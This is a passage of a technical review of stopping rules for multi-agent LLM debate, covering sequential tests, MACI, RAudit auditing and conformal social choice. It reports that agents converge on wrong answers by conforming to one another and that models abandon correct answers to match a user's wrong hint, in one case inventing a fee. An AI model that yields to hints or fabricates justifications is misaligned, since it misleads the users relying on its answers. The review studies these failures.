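Morandi considers correlations of 0.2 to 0.5 plausible for real debates and concludes that the test remains a useful approximation. That conclusion is fair for these curves, but the error rates more than quadruple from the first row to the last, and they stay near 5% only because they start far below it. If every score repeated the first, the test would declare a false consensus in about 12% of unconverged debates within eight rounds.

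The test is better suited to repeated sampling from a single model, because separately generated samples are independent. Lee, Qi and colleagues (2025) use it in *ConSol* to stop sampling once one answer is clearly the most common. They report accuracy comparable to that of the usual 40 to 64 samples, with much less computation. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) describes newer "anytime-valid" tests for the same task, whose error limits hold no matter when the user stops. These methods certify which answer the model gives most often, but that answer may still be wrong.

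Debate also breaks the assumption that all scores come from the same distribution. The test assumes that a group is either converged or not from the first round to the last, but a debate is meant to move the group from one state to the other. Suppose the agents begin divided and come together, with scores of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.80. A score of 0.80 in the first round would have stopped the debate, but here the total is only 0.95 after three rounds because the early disagreement still counts against consensus. An opening score of 0.20 would end the debate before any agent could be persuaded.

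### Simulated savings

Most of the paper's figures come from simulations, including its claim that the test roughly halves the number of rounds. On simulated MMLU questions, the test used an average of 2.38 rounds instead of five and identified the right hypothesis 98.3% of the time. Morandi chose the Beta curves by searching for ones that would produce the planned number of rounds, so the reduction is not evidence about real debates. The 98.3% is how often the test identified which curve the scores came from, not how often the agents answered correctly.

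The simulation also compares the test with a simple stability rule that stops when the score changes by no more than 0.05. That rule identified the right hypothesis 50.1% of the time, no better than chance. This was to be expected because the simulated scores were independent draws, so two similar scores in a row were a coincidence. In a real debate, a steady score may be informative.

### Two benchmarks, opposite results

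In the real test, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 200 questions from MMLU. Claude Opus 4.6 was also the judge. Morandi compared the sequential test with a five-round debate and with a majority vote using one answer from each model. The first answers count as round one, so five rounds take 15 calls.

| | Accuracy | Average rounds | Calls per question |
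|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, one round and a vote | 99.0% | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| GSM8K, five rounds | 99.0% | 5.00 | 15.00 |
| GSM8K, sequential test | 97.0% | 1.01 | 4.06 |
| MMLU, one round and a vote | 94.4% | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| MMLU, five rounds | 93.8% | 5.00 | 15.00 |
| MMLU, sequential test | 94.2% | 7.99 | 31.96 |

On GSM8K, the test cut the number of calls by a factor of 3.7 compared with a five-round debate. On MMLU, it reached the cap on 99.5% of the questions and used 2.1 times as many calls as the five-round debate. The simulation had predicted that it would reach the cap on 0.4% of them.

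None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant. With about 200 questions per method, the margin of error on a difference is roughly 4.4 points. The two-point drop on GSM8K probably has little to do with the stopping rule. On 98% of those questions, the test stopped after the first answers and took a majority vote, as the cheapest method does. The gap is four questions, and the models may have produced different answers when sampled again.

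The comparison with five rounds therefore makes the test look more useful than it is. A single round and a vote did as well as debate on both benchmarks, using three calls per question, so debate added no benefit for a stopping rule to preserve. Choi and colleagues found much the same with smaller models. Even when agents do debate, simple limits can work about as well as adaptive rules. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026), a short fixed cutoff was about as accurate as two rules based on the agents' answers and used fewer tokens.

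### Agreement or correctness

The opposite results come from the calibration. As first described, the test distinguishes groups that agree from groups that don't. For the real experiment, Morandi instead fitted one curve to debates that ended in a wrong answer after all eight rounds and the other to debates that ended in a right one. "Consensus" then means that the scores look like those of a group heading for a correct answer.

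On GSM8K, the curves were far apart, with a mean score of 0.38 for wrong debates and 0.85 for right ones. On MMLU, the means were 0.95 for wrong debates and 0.93 for right ones. The agents there agreed just as firmly when they were wrong, so the judge's score contained almost no information about correctness. A perfect score of 1.00 on one GSM8K question added 266.7 to the total. Under the MMLU curves, the same score adds less than 0.2, and eight in a row would still fall well short of 2.94.

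Morandi reads the MMLU result as the test working properly, since it did not stop on a meaningless signal. I think this is partly right. If the test had been calibrated on agreement, it would probably have stopped almost every MMLU debate in round one, at about four calls per question, and given right and wrong answers the same "consensus" label. The test as run wasted calls but avoided that misleading label. However, most of the benefit comes from the calibration, not from running the test. Once 40 questions with known answers have shown that the two curves coincide, there is no reason to run eight rounds on the next 200.

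Other evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond this judge. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), which mainly studied models judging whether code is correct, found that most of the unanimity after debate would have formed without the agents exchanging anything. It argues that debate largely erases the disagreement that could have warned of an error. Morandi suggests that a judge given the whole transcript or the models' internal probabilities might be better at telling correct agreement from incorrect agreement.

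Each benchmark had only 40 calibration questions, and at GSM8K's 99% accuracy, fewer than one would be expected to end in a wrong answer. The curve for wrong debates must therefore rest on very few cases. This makes the value of 266.7 hard to believe, since it implies a perfect score is practically impossible when the group is wrong.

The test gave six wrong answers on GSM8K and declared consensus on about 196 of the 200 questions, so at least two of the six wrong answers were labeled "consensus". The target rate for this error was 5% of the debates heading for a wrong answer. Six cases are too few to show that the test missed its target, and more rounds might have corrected some of them, but they don't support the 5% figure.

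### Learning when to stop

A designer can also train a model to decide when to stop. *Meta-Moderator* (Hu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses two debaters and a moderator model. After each round, the moderator reads the question and the debaters' latest responses, then either continues the debate or stops it and gives a final answer. It must answer after the fifth round if it hasn't already.

The moderator was trained by reinforcement learning on debates on 500 questions each from GSM8K and MMLU. For each recorded debate state, it generated eight possible decisions, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. A decision was rewarded for following the required format and, if it stopped the debate, for giving the right answer. It was also rewarded for stopping when either debater had the right answer and for continuing when neither did. Unlike any rule based on agreement,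 this last reward favours stopping while the debaters still disagree, provided one of them is right.

With Llama 3.1 8B in all three roles, the moderator scored higher than a majority vote on all five benchmarks. To find the source of the gain, Hu, Wan and colleagues separated the decision to stop from the choice of an answer. AMC and MATH500 contain competition math problems, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning.

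| | GSM8K | AMC | MATH500 | StrategyQA | MMLU | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no moderator | 79.0% | 25.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% | 61.8% | 52.0% |
| Moderator stops, majority vote picks | 79.4% | 24.1% | 29.4% | 66.2% | 62.4% | 52.3% |
| Moderator stops, untrained judge picks | 80.4% | 27.7% | 33.6% | 66.8% | 62.2% | 54.1% |
| Three rounds, moderator picks | 81.8% | 24.1% | 28.0% | 62.0% | 63.6% | 51.9% |
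| Moderator does both | 83.8% | 27.7% | 35.8% | 72.0% | 67.2% | 57.3% |

Accuracy barely changed when only the stopping time was improved, or only the choice of answer after a fixed three rounds. Improving both raised mean accuracy by about five points. Both were needed because the moderator learned in training to stop as soon as one debater is right, which helps only if the method for choosing the answer can identify that debater. A majority vote can't, because two debaters who disagree produce a tie. If the moderator must wait until round three, the debater who was right may have changed its answer by then.

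The errors fit this account. On 500 MMLU questions, the untrained moderator received a correct answer from at least one debater 385 times but chose a wrong one in 77 of those cases. The trained moderator received a correct answer only 351 times, partly because it stopped sooner, and chose a wrong one in 15 of those. It also used about 4,000 tokens per MMLU question, compared with 13,200 for debate with a majority vote.

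The gains are less impressive when compared with a single agent. On GSM8K, one Llama model reasoning step by step scored 83.4% with about 340 tokens per question, while the moderated debate scored 83.8% with about 3,500. On MMLU, however, the debate beat the single agent by 4.6 points.

The moderator guarantees only that the debate ends by the fifth round. Unlike Wald's test, it does not limit its error rate. It also cannot report doubt. If neither debater ever finds the right answer, training rewards the moderator for continuing until the fifth round, when it has to give an answer anyway.

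## MACI and RAudit: stopping on measured disagreement and refusing with reasons

If agents state probabilities, a system can measure how far apart they are after each round and use that to decide whether to continue. Chang and Chang's MACI (Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence) stops a debate once the disagreement is no longer shrinking. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) describes a related system that stops once the disagreement is small and declines to answer if it stays large.

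### Putting a number on disagreement

Both systems use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is built from entropy, a measure of how uncertain a set of probabilities is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

With two options, entropy is 1 for a 50/50 split and 0 for complete certainty. The divergence is the entropy of the pooled probabilities $\bar p$ minus the average entropy of the $n$ agents' own probabilities $p_i$:

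$$JS = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i)$$

Suppose one agent gives A 90% and B 10%, and a second agent gives the reverse. The pool is 50/50, with an entropy of 1. Each agent's entropy is 0.47, so the divergence is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. If both agents had stated 50/50, the pool would be the same, but each agent's entropy would be 1 and the divergence would be 0. The measure therefore distinguishes agents that disagree from agents that are each unsure. For two agents, it ranges from 0 to 1.

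The divergence can be low even when the agents favour different answers. If one agent gives answer A a 63% probability and the other gives it 37%, the divergence is only about 0.05, though a vote would be tied.

The agents also have to use the same set of labels. In one of MACI's worked cases, GPT-4o proposed dengue, chikungunya and Zika, while Gemini proposed a viral infection, an autoimmune disease or a bacterial infection. All three of GPT-4o's candidates are viral infections, but the lists share no label, so the formula gives the maximum of 1. The paper's tables give 0.56, and its transcript gives 1.366, which is above the maximum.

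### MACI's two dials and its plateau rule

MACI has two agents and a moderator. In each round, both agents make claims, cite passages and state probabilities. The moderator controls two dials. The first sets how contentious the agents are. It usually falls from 0.9, where the agents are prompted to challenge each other aggressively, to 0.5 or 0.3, where they build on what they agree about. The second sets how good an argument must be to enter the record, and it rises during the debate.

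The moderator tracks four signals:

- **Disagreement** is the Jensen–Shannon divergence.
- **Overlap** is the share of all cited passages that both agents cite. If each cites four passages and two are the same, overlap is 2 out of 6, or 0.33.
- **Evidence quality** measures how close the cited passages are in meaning to a reference profile for the task.
- **Argument quality** is a score from 0 to 1, called CRIT, that judge models give for evidence, logic and relevance. It also determines how much weight each agent has in the pool.

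The plateau rule measures each fall in disagreement relative to the level before it, so a fall from 0.50 to 0.49 counts as 2% progress and a fall from 0.05 to 0.04 counts as 20%. It measures progress in the entropy of the pool in a similar way and smooths both figures over recent rounds. The debate stops when both stay below small thresholds for two rounds in a row, provided that evidence quality is above the current filter and overlap is at least 0.30. It also stops if it runs out of budget or if the arguments stay poor.

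Disagreement can plateau at any level, so MACI can stop while the agents are still far apart. It returns the pooled probabilities, the record of the debate and a list of information to collect next. In the dengue case, it returned dengue at 60%, questions about travel and bleeding, and a list of laboratory tests. Chang and Chang leave it to future work to test whether following such a list improves the answer.

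The dengue case is a poor illustration of the rule because the debate stopped when the agents came to agree, before progress had levelled off. Disagreement fell from 0.56 to 0.37 to 0.02 over three rounds, with the largest drop in the last round.

### Diagnosis and news

The main experiment used 1,500 symptom lists covering 30 diseases. Pairs of models drawn from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to name the disease without being given options. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

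| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Tokens per case | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 72.1% | 0.126 | 6,800 | 1.0 |
| Majority vote, 20 answers | 73.9% | 0.139 | 92,300 | 1.0 |
| Self-consistency, 20 samples | 74.7% | 0.147 | 128,600 | 1.0 |
| Debate, fixed contentiousness | 74.1% | 0.103 | 22,600 | 3.3 |
| MACI | 77.8% | 0.081 | 18,400 | 2.7 |

MACI was the most accurate and best calibrated. It used 19% fewer tokens than the fixed debate, but 2.7 times as many as a single model. The choice of models mattered about as much as the method. GPT-4o with Claude scored 78.6%, while Claude with Gemini scored 74.5%, about a point more than GPT-4o alone in the same comparison (73.4%).

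Most of the errors are due to the open format. When the models could choose from a list of the 30 diseases, accuracy was 95–97%. A doctor has no such list, so the open format is the more realistic test, but it partly measures whether a model picks the dataset's name for a condition.

Chang and Chang also removed parts of the system one at a time. Accuracy fell by 5.2 points without the evidence filter, by 3.9 with contentiousness always high, and by 6.0 with it always low. They didn't test replacing the plateau rule with a fixed number of rounds. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, so a cap of three might have done as well.

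In the second experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus rated 619 news articles about political scandals on a five-point scale from −2 to +2. One agent started with a Democratic framing and the other with a Republican one. MACI's ratings were on average 0.12 from neutral, compared with 0.38 for a debate without the contentiousness schedule and 0.51 for the average of Democratic and Republican human raters. MACI had a calibration error of 0.093 and used 8,200 tokens per article, compared with 0.127 and 11,700 for the unscheduled debate.

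Chang and Chang describe this as narrowing the partisan gap by 68%. However, the measure is distance from neutral, so a program that rated every article 0 would get a perfect score, even though some articles about scandals are slanted.

### An auditor that can't see the answer

RAudit adds an auditor, a separate model that reads an agent's reasoning without knowing the correct answer. The auditor checks only whether the steps support the conclusion. In one arithmetic problem, a model worked out that 20 + 25 = 45 but answered 50 because the user had suggested it. The auditor pointed out the contradiction, and the model changed its answer to 45.

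The auditor gives four scores between 0 and 1, for whether the conclusion follows from the steps, whether evidence supports each claim, whether the agent considered alternatives, and whether the evidence is the right kind for a causal claim. A correlation, for example, is not enough to show what an intervention would do. The target for the combined score is 0.8.

With two agents, RAudit combines this score with the divergence. If the agents reason poorly, the moderator makes them more contentious when they agree and asks for better arguments when they disagree. RAudit treats a fall in disagreement as suspicious if overlap falls too, because the agents are then converging without relying on the same evidence. This check could catch an agent that gives in, but not two agents misled by the same passage.

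### How fast disagreement has to shrink

RAudit's debates end when the divergence stays below a threshold $e$. Chang and Geng prove that this happens quickly if disagreement shrinks on average by a factor $k$, less than 1, in every round:

$$\mathbb{E}[D_{t+1} \mid \text{the debate so far}] \leq k\,D_t$$

Here $D_t$ is the divergence after round $t$. Applying the inequality once per round gives $\mathbb{E}[D_t] \leq k^t D_0$. The right-hand side reaches $e$ when

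$$t = \frac{\log(D_0/e)}{\log(1/k)}.$$

Starting from 0.5 with $k = 0.6$, the bound on average disagreement falls to 0.30, 0.18, 0.108, 0.065 and 0.039, dropping below 0.05 in the fifth round. The number of rounds grows only logarithmically as the threshold shrinks, so a threshold ten times smaller adds four or five rounds.

The result concerns the average, so single debates can take longer. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a debate is still above the threshold is at most its expected divergence divided by the threshold. After five rounds, this bound is 0.039/0.05, or 78%, which is a weak guarantee. It falls to 5% after 11 rounds. Chang and Geng report that, in practice, divergence is multiplied by about 0.7 each round. At that rate, the average would not fall below 0.05 until the seventh round, but their experiments allow only five.

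MACI's proof makes the more specific assumption that each agent moves part of the way towards the group's average, plus some noise. Two agents at 90% and 10% who each move halfway to the average end up at 70% and 30%, and the divergence drops from 0.53 to 0.12. Without noise, this averaging can never increase disagreement.

The proof accounts for the noise by letting the moderator discard any update that increases disagreement, which makes "non-increasing dispersion" true by construction. But the moderator would also discard the update of an agent that moves away from the group because it noticed a symptom everyone else missed. The published algorithm filters arguments by quality but doesn't include the discard step, which the appendix describes as a one-line change.

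The proof that MACI's plateau rule ends the debate has two further gaps. It assumes that some signal keeps improving as long as the debate continues, but a quality score that alternately rises and falls would also prevent a plateau. The rule also requires an overlap of 0.30, which two agents that rely on different sources may never reach. As in the other systems, only a limit on rounds or budget guarantees that the debate ends.

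### When disagreement doesn't shrink

LLM agents don't simply average each other's answers. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, ran 90 discussions in which three agents diagnosed diseases from symptoms, each seeing one neighbour's answer. An averaging model explained only 12–30% of the variation in how the agents' probabilities changed, even on the data used to fit it. Sometimes the probability of the correct disease rose above every agent's starting value, which averaging can't produce.

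Pokharel and Dantu suggest that each agent is also pulled towards a hidden belief of its own. A model that includes this pull predicted new runs much better than averaging did for Llama 3.1 70B, but worse than averaging for gpt-oss-20b. If agents have different hidden beliefs, their disagreement will level off above zero.

The same thing happened in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), which made some simulated agents stubborn. Opposing camps held their positions, the other agents settled in between, and the spread of opinion stayed stable. Debates can also stall when no agent has been made stubborn. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) studied two-agent debates on a hard multiple-choice exam and interprets about 10% of those that began in disagreement as never resolved.

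Most groups converge, but they can converge on a wrong answer. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, found that agents who initially disagreed soon agreed and stayed in agreement. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than among agents who reconsidered the question for as many rounds without seeing one another's answers. A contraction factor well below 1 can therefore be a sign that agents are copying one another.

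If disagreement levels off at 0.2, MACI's plateau rule can stop there, but a rule that requires disagreement to fall to 0.05 never will. Chang and Geng list contradictory evidence and missing evidence among the reasons disagreement may not shrink. RAudit therefore has a round cap and another way to end.

### Informed refusal

If the agents reach the cap with a reasoning score of at least 0.8 but still disagree strongly, RAudit returns an "informed refusal" instead of an answer. The refusal lists the disputed answers, the missing evidence and a question that would settle the matter. If two agents remained split between dengue and chikungunya, for example, it could list both diseases, laboratory results as the missing evidence, and the question "What is the result of a dengue antigen test?" If the reasoning is poor as well, RAudit reports a failure.

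A refusal with reasons is more useful than a bare "no consensus" because it helps a person decide what to do next. The approach also treats disagreement between well-argued positions as a sign that the available evidence can't settle the question. That is reasonable if the agents have considered the same evidence carefully, but they may also disagree because one of them made an error that the auditor missed.

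The opposite case, agreement with poor reasoning, is less well protected. In the paper's description, the system may return an agreed answer only if the reasoning is good, but the printed algorithm returns the pooled probabilities whenever disagreement stays low, regardless of the reasoning score.

The experiments don't test refusal after disagreement. The main ones audited one model at a time, so there was no disagreement between agents to measure. In that mode, "informed refusal" means that the reasoning score is still below 0.8 at the cap. Chang and Geng don't report how often either kind of refusal occurred, whether it was justified or whether the question helped. They present the short audits, which averaged between 1.5 and 2 rounds, as consistent with their termination result, but the length of these audits doesn't show whether disagreement between agents shrinks.

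The experiments test whether blind auditing improves answers. On school mathematics with a wrong hint in the prompt, six models lost 4.0 to 8.8 points of accuracy, and a sternly worded audit recovered 2.6 to 6.4 points. On causal questions, the effect of the most rigorous audit ranged from a 2.2-point loss for GPT-4o to a 9.7-point gain for Llama 3.3 70B. In 51 causal cases, all five models stayed wrong whatever the auditor told them, often because their reasoning was consistent but biased from the start.

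*CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 5,147 causal questions, provides some evidence on the quality of refusals. In one question, golfers who use a certain brand of ball score better, but they are also more experienced. A good refusal has to identify this problem, ask for a comparison between equally skilled players, and decline to endorse the claim that the ball improves scores until that comparison is available, so answering only "more research is needed" doesn't count.

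On 1,000 of these questions, five models identified the flaw in 77–91% of cases. But in about half of all cases, they identified it and still failed to correct their final answer. This supports RAudit's design, in which a fixed rule decides whether to refuse and the model only supplies the reasons.

However, those reasons may be wrong. RAudit's auditor was right 86% of the time when it named confounding (a common cause behind both events) as the flaw, 33% when it named selection bias, and 14.5% when it named feedback loops. A person given a refusal based on the wrong diagnosis would look for the wrong evidence.

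### How much depends on the judge

Both systems rely on a language model to judge how good an argument is. In MACI, its judgments determine which arguments enter the record and how much weight each agent gets. In RAudit, they are used to distinguish a refusal from a failure. Morandi's experiment showed that a judge's score can be just as high when agents agree on a wrong answer as when they agree on a right one.

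Chang and Chang use three judges from different model families than the debaters and hide which agent wrote what. On 150 arguments, the judges agreed moderately (0.68 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Replacing the main judge changed the winner in two or three of 100 debates, and reversing the order of the debaters changed scores by 0.04 on average. These checks show that the scores are fairly consistent but not that they are right, and Chang and Chang say a systematic comparison with human experts is still needed. They also warn that weaker judges may be less stable.

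Chang and Geng tested the effect of a stronger judge. They had GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 assess the same responses to 1,000 causal questions, before and after critique. The table gives the number of answers that the critique corrected minus the number it made wrong, according to each judge.

| Model under audit | GPT-4o as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +42 | +36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +30 | −11 |
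| GPT-3.5 | +20 | −10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +11 | −5 |
| GPT-4o | −10 | −42 |

For three of the five models, using the stronger judge reversed the conclusion about whether critique helped. MACI's swap test could not have revealed this kind of problem because it exchanged judges of roughly similar ability.

An auditor can also introduce errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered $9,500 when asked how much a house purchase exceeded a budget. A politely worded audit then asked whether the user's wrong hint of 11,403 meant the model had missed a setup fee. Claude invented the fee and changed its answer to $11,403.

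## Conformal Social Choice: reporting a set of answers or deferring

Conformal Social Choice, designed by Wang and colleagues, relies on questions with known answers rather than a model that judges arguments. It first runs the debate on these questions and measures how much probability the group gave to each correct answer. It then uses those measurements to work out how many answers it must list for a new question so that the correct one is usually among them. The system acts on the answer if the list has only one and defers if it has several.

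The debate always ends because its length is fixed. Three agents each give an opening answer and then revise it in three rounds, which takes 12 model calls per question.

### From stated probabilities to a list

The method has five steps:

1. The agents debate, and in every round each one states a probability for every option.
2. The system pools these probabilities with equal weights.
3. It does the same for every question in a calibration set and gives each one a score, which is 1 minus the pooled probability of the correct answer.
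4. It sorts these scores and picks one near the top as the threshold.
5. For a new question, it lists every option whose own score is no higher than the threshold.

In symbols, the score of calibration question $x_i$ with correct answer $y_i$ is

$$s_i = 1 - P(y_i \mid x_i).$$

A group that gave the correct answer 90% gets a score of 0.10, and a group that gave it 5% gets 0.95. With $n$ calibration questions and a tolerated miss rate of $\alpha$, the threshold $\hat q$ is the $k$-th smallest score, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up. For 99 questions and a miss rate of 5%, $k$ is 95. The list for a new question $x$ is then

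$$C(x) = \{\,y : 1 - P(y \mid x) \leq \hat q\,\}.$$

Suppose the threshold is 0.80, so the list includes every option with a pooled probability of at least 0.20. In the earlier example, the three agents' pooled probabilities were 0.47 for A, 0.43 for B and 0.10 for C. The list contains A and B, so the system defers to the reviewer, who can see from the list that C is no longer a serious candidate. If all three agents had given A 0.90 and the other two options 0.05 each, the list would contain only A, and the system would act on it even if A were wrong.

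A list can also be empty. With a threshold of 0.40, an option needs a pooled probability of at least 0.60 to be included, and none of the three options in the example reaches that. The system then sends the whole question to a person for review.

### Why the coverage guarantee holds

Steps 3 to 5 use split conformal prediction, named for keeping the calibration questions separate from any data used to build the model. It requires the calibration questions and the new question to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have appeared is equally likely. Drawing them all at random from the same pool satisfies this requirement.

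Suppose we knew the correct answers to 99 calibration questions and one new question, and scored each answer. Because the questions are exchangeable, the new question's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. If it ranks among the lowest 95, it is no higher than the 95th smallest calibration score, so the chance of this is 95%, and ties can only raise it. The correct answer is on the list exactly when its score is no higher than this threshold, so the list contains it with a probability of at least 95%.

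The coverage guarantee requires no assumptions about the agents. It holds even if they are overconfident, copy one another or state meaningless numbers. Poor probabilities make the lists longer, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* explains for conformal methods in general. Agents that stated random numbers would reach 95% coverage only by listing nearly every option. Wang and colleagues' contribution is to apply an existing theorem to the group's pooled output, so that no single agent has to be well calibrated.

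The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets. A threshold from 99 questions may by chance be slightly too strict or too lenient, so its coverage typically varies by about two percentage points. When Wang and colleagues split their data at random 20 times, average coverage was between 94.4% and 95.6% in every subject and round, with a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.7 points.

Coverage can fail if new questions differ from the calibration questions, for example because they come from a later year's exam. But even with randomly divided data, coverage on physics questions was only 90.5% to 92.6% for a second group of agents. This is hard to explain, because with about 650 questions in each half of the data, random variation would usually leave coverage within 2.5 points of the target.

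### How often unanimous groups were wrong

In the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B answered questions in eight subjects from MMLU-Pro, an exam with up to ten options per question. Half of each subject's questions served as the calibration set, and the other half, 4,158 in all, tested the method.

The agents initially disagreed on 1,963 of the test questions. They had reached a wrong consensus on 14.2% of these after the first round, 21.1% after the second, and 23.9% (469 questions) by the last, so these errors increased as the debates went on. The agents were also unanimously wrong on 117 questions where they had agreed from the start, which brought the total to 586. Almost every debate ended in unanimity, and the unanimous answer was wrong about 15% of the time.

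Wang and colleagues attribute the wrong consensus to social reinforcement, in which agents give in to what the others seem to believe. That is plausible, but these figures don't measure how often it happened. Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification*, point out that agents with the same biases make the same errors, which can look like strong agreement. Debate also raised the accuracy of the majority vote in all eight subjects, by 0.8 to 12.4 points, so the group would probably have got many of the 469 questions wrong without debate. Batra and colleagues' comparison with agents who reconsidered alone is better evidence that discussion itself adds unanimous errors.

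With a 95% target, Conformal Social Choice would have deferred on 480 of the 586 unanimous errors (81.9%) because the final list contained more than one answer. A system that acts on any unanimous answer would have acted on all 586. Conformal Social Choice would also have deferred on 31.9% of the 3,434 correct agreements, or roughly 1,100, so about 70% of the unanimous answers sent for review would have been correct. Of the unanimous answers it did act on, only about 4% were wrong.

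### Law and mathematics

These averages hide large differences between subjects. The table compares law and mathematics, again with a 95% target.

| | Law | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold after the last round | 0.997 | 0.740 |
| Pooled probability needed to make the list | 0.3% | 26% |
| Average length of the final list | 6.91 | 1.01 |
| Questions automated | 6.2% | 98.2% |
| Wrong agreements flagged | 97.5% | 11.4% |
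| Correct agreements flagged | 95.9% | 0.6% |

On law questions, the agents were often confident in a wrong answer and gave the correct one almost no probability. To include the correct answer 95% of the time, the system has to list every option with a pooled probability of at least 0.3%. That is usually most of the options, so the system defers on almost every question.

In mathematics, the group was right about 94% of the time, so the system can come close to 95% coverage by listing only the group's top answer. The agents agreed on a wrong answer for 35 of the 676 questions (5.2%), and the system flagged four of these. Because the target allows a 5% miss rate, the system can let nearly all 35 errors through and still come close to meeting it.

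Wang and colleagues describe law as a success because a system should often decline to act in a subject where its answers are unreliable. Caution is justified in law, where about a third of the unanimous answers were wrong. But the method barely distinguishes right from wrong agreements in law, and sending every law question to a person would have given reviewers only 34 more of the 551 questions. Law also accounts for a third of the errors flagged in the experiment. Across the other seven subjects, the method flagged about 76% of wrong agreements and 25% of correct ones.

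The user can change the target. Lowering it from 95% to 90% raises the automated share from 6.2% to 20.9% in law and from 78.8% to 98.8% in chemistry. In mathematics, the share falls slightly, to 97.8%, because an option then needs a pooled probability of 87% to be listed, so a question that splits the agents can end up with an empty list.

Results on other tests were similar. With Amazon Nova Pro in place of Qwen, the method flagged 77.4% of wrong agreements and 27.2% of correct ones across five subjects. On LogiQA, a logical reasoning benchmark, it flagged 90.8% of wrong agreements but also 74.2% of correct ones. On GPQA Extended, which covers graduate-level science, it flagged 87.3% of wrong agreements but also 61.6% of correct ones. The lists didn't narrow the choice much on these two benchmarks, averaging 3.00 of the four options on LogiQA and 2.75 on GPQA Extended.

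### A single answer can still be wrong

Coverage of 95% applies to all lists together, so single answers can be right less than 95% of the time. A list of all ten options always includes the correct one, so every miss falls on a shorter list. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 lists contain every option and 50 lists miss the correct answer. All 50 are among the other 500, where the miss rate is 10%. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) makes this point about conformal methods in general and proposes a way to control the miss rate among the informative lists alone.

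Coverage does imply a weaker limit on wrong actions. Acting on a wrong single answer is one way to miss, so at a round chosen in advance, wrong actions make up at most 5% of *all* questions. As a share of the questions on which the system acts, the limit is

$$\Pr(\text{wrong} \mid \text{act}) \leq \frac{\alpha}{\Pr(\text{act})}.$$

The upper limit on the system's probability of being wrong when it acts is close to 5% if it acts on nearly every question, as in mathematics, but 83% if it acts on 6% of them, as in law. *Why Consensus Is Not Correctness in Multi-Agent AI*, an essay on co-author Jae Oh Woo's website, says this probability is bounded, which is true only in the weak sense that the limit depends on how often the system acts.

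The single answers were much more accurate than the limit requires. Wang and colleagues report that those appearing before the last round were 90.0% to 96.8% accurate, depending on the subject. The largest improvement over acting on consensus was in law, from 67.9% to 90.0%. However, the 90.0% comes from about 30 questions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 73% to 98%. The improvement also comes entirely from selecting which cases to act on, as the paper acknowledges.

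### Stopping at the first single answer

The coverage guarantee applies to a round chosen in advance. To save model calls, Wang and colleagues also tested a system that stops as soon as a list contains only one answer, but the guarantee doesn't cover this stopping rule.

Each question can produce four lists, one after the opening answers and one after each of the three rounds. Suppose that at each stage, a different five out of 100 questions get a list containing only a wrong answer. Coverage is 95% at every stage, but a system that acts on the first single-answer list could be wrong on all 20 of those questions. Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets*, explain that choosing the smallest of several valid lists generally breaks the coverage guarantee. A list is sometimes short because it leaves out the correct answer, and a rule that favors short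 lists will tend to select those cases.

In a real debate, the four lists tend to be wrong on the same questions because the agents carry their beliefs from one round to the next. The published figures imply that the early-stopping system acted wrongly on about 140 of the 4,158 questions (3.3%), compared with about 110 if it had always waited for the last round. Both rates are below 5%, though the early-stopping rate in mathematics was about 5.3%. The difference between stopping early and waiting was small in this experiment, but the theory does not guarantee that it will be small elsewhere.

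The simplest fix is to divide the allowed error rate among the lists. If each of the four has 98.75% coverage, the chance that any of them omits the correct answer is at most 5%, and the system can stop at any point. However, higher coverage requires longer lists, which leaves fewer questions the system can automate. In an experiment with a 99% target, the average list after the last round contained 9.20 options in law and 4.03 in mathematics. Even with early stopping, the system automated no law questions and 17.7% of chemistry questions, compared with 78.8% of chemistry questions at the 95% target.

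Debate makes the lists even longer at a 99% target. As the agents become more confident, the probability they assign to the correct answer falls towards zero on the few questions they get wrong. To meet the target, the lists must include the correct answer to most of those questions too, so the threshold rises to almost 1 and nearly every option qualifies. In mathematics, the average list grew from 2.58 to 4.03 options between the second and third rounds.

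Another repair is to calibrate the whole procedure, including the decision to stop. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) proves, for repeated sampling, that coverage still holds under early stopping if the decision to stop depends only on the question and the agent's outputs. A designer could apply the same idea to debate by stopping every calibration debate at the first unanimous round and setting one threshold from the scores at that point. The single-answer rule doesn't meet the paper's condition, because its thresholds come from the correct answers to the same calibration questions. A designer could fix the stopping rule with one set of questions and calibrate the final list with another, but that list might then contain more than one answer.

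In *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) divide the tolerated errors unevenly, using a separate set of questions to find a good division. They tested this on single models that look up information in up to three turns. Coverage stayed at or above the target in nearly every case. The method reduced the number of turns by between 0 and about 40%, and the lists averaged from 2 to 43 answers, depending on the model and benchmark.

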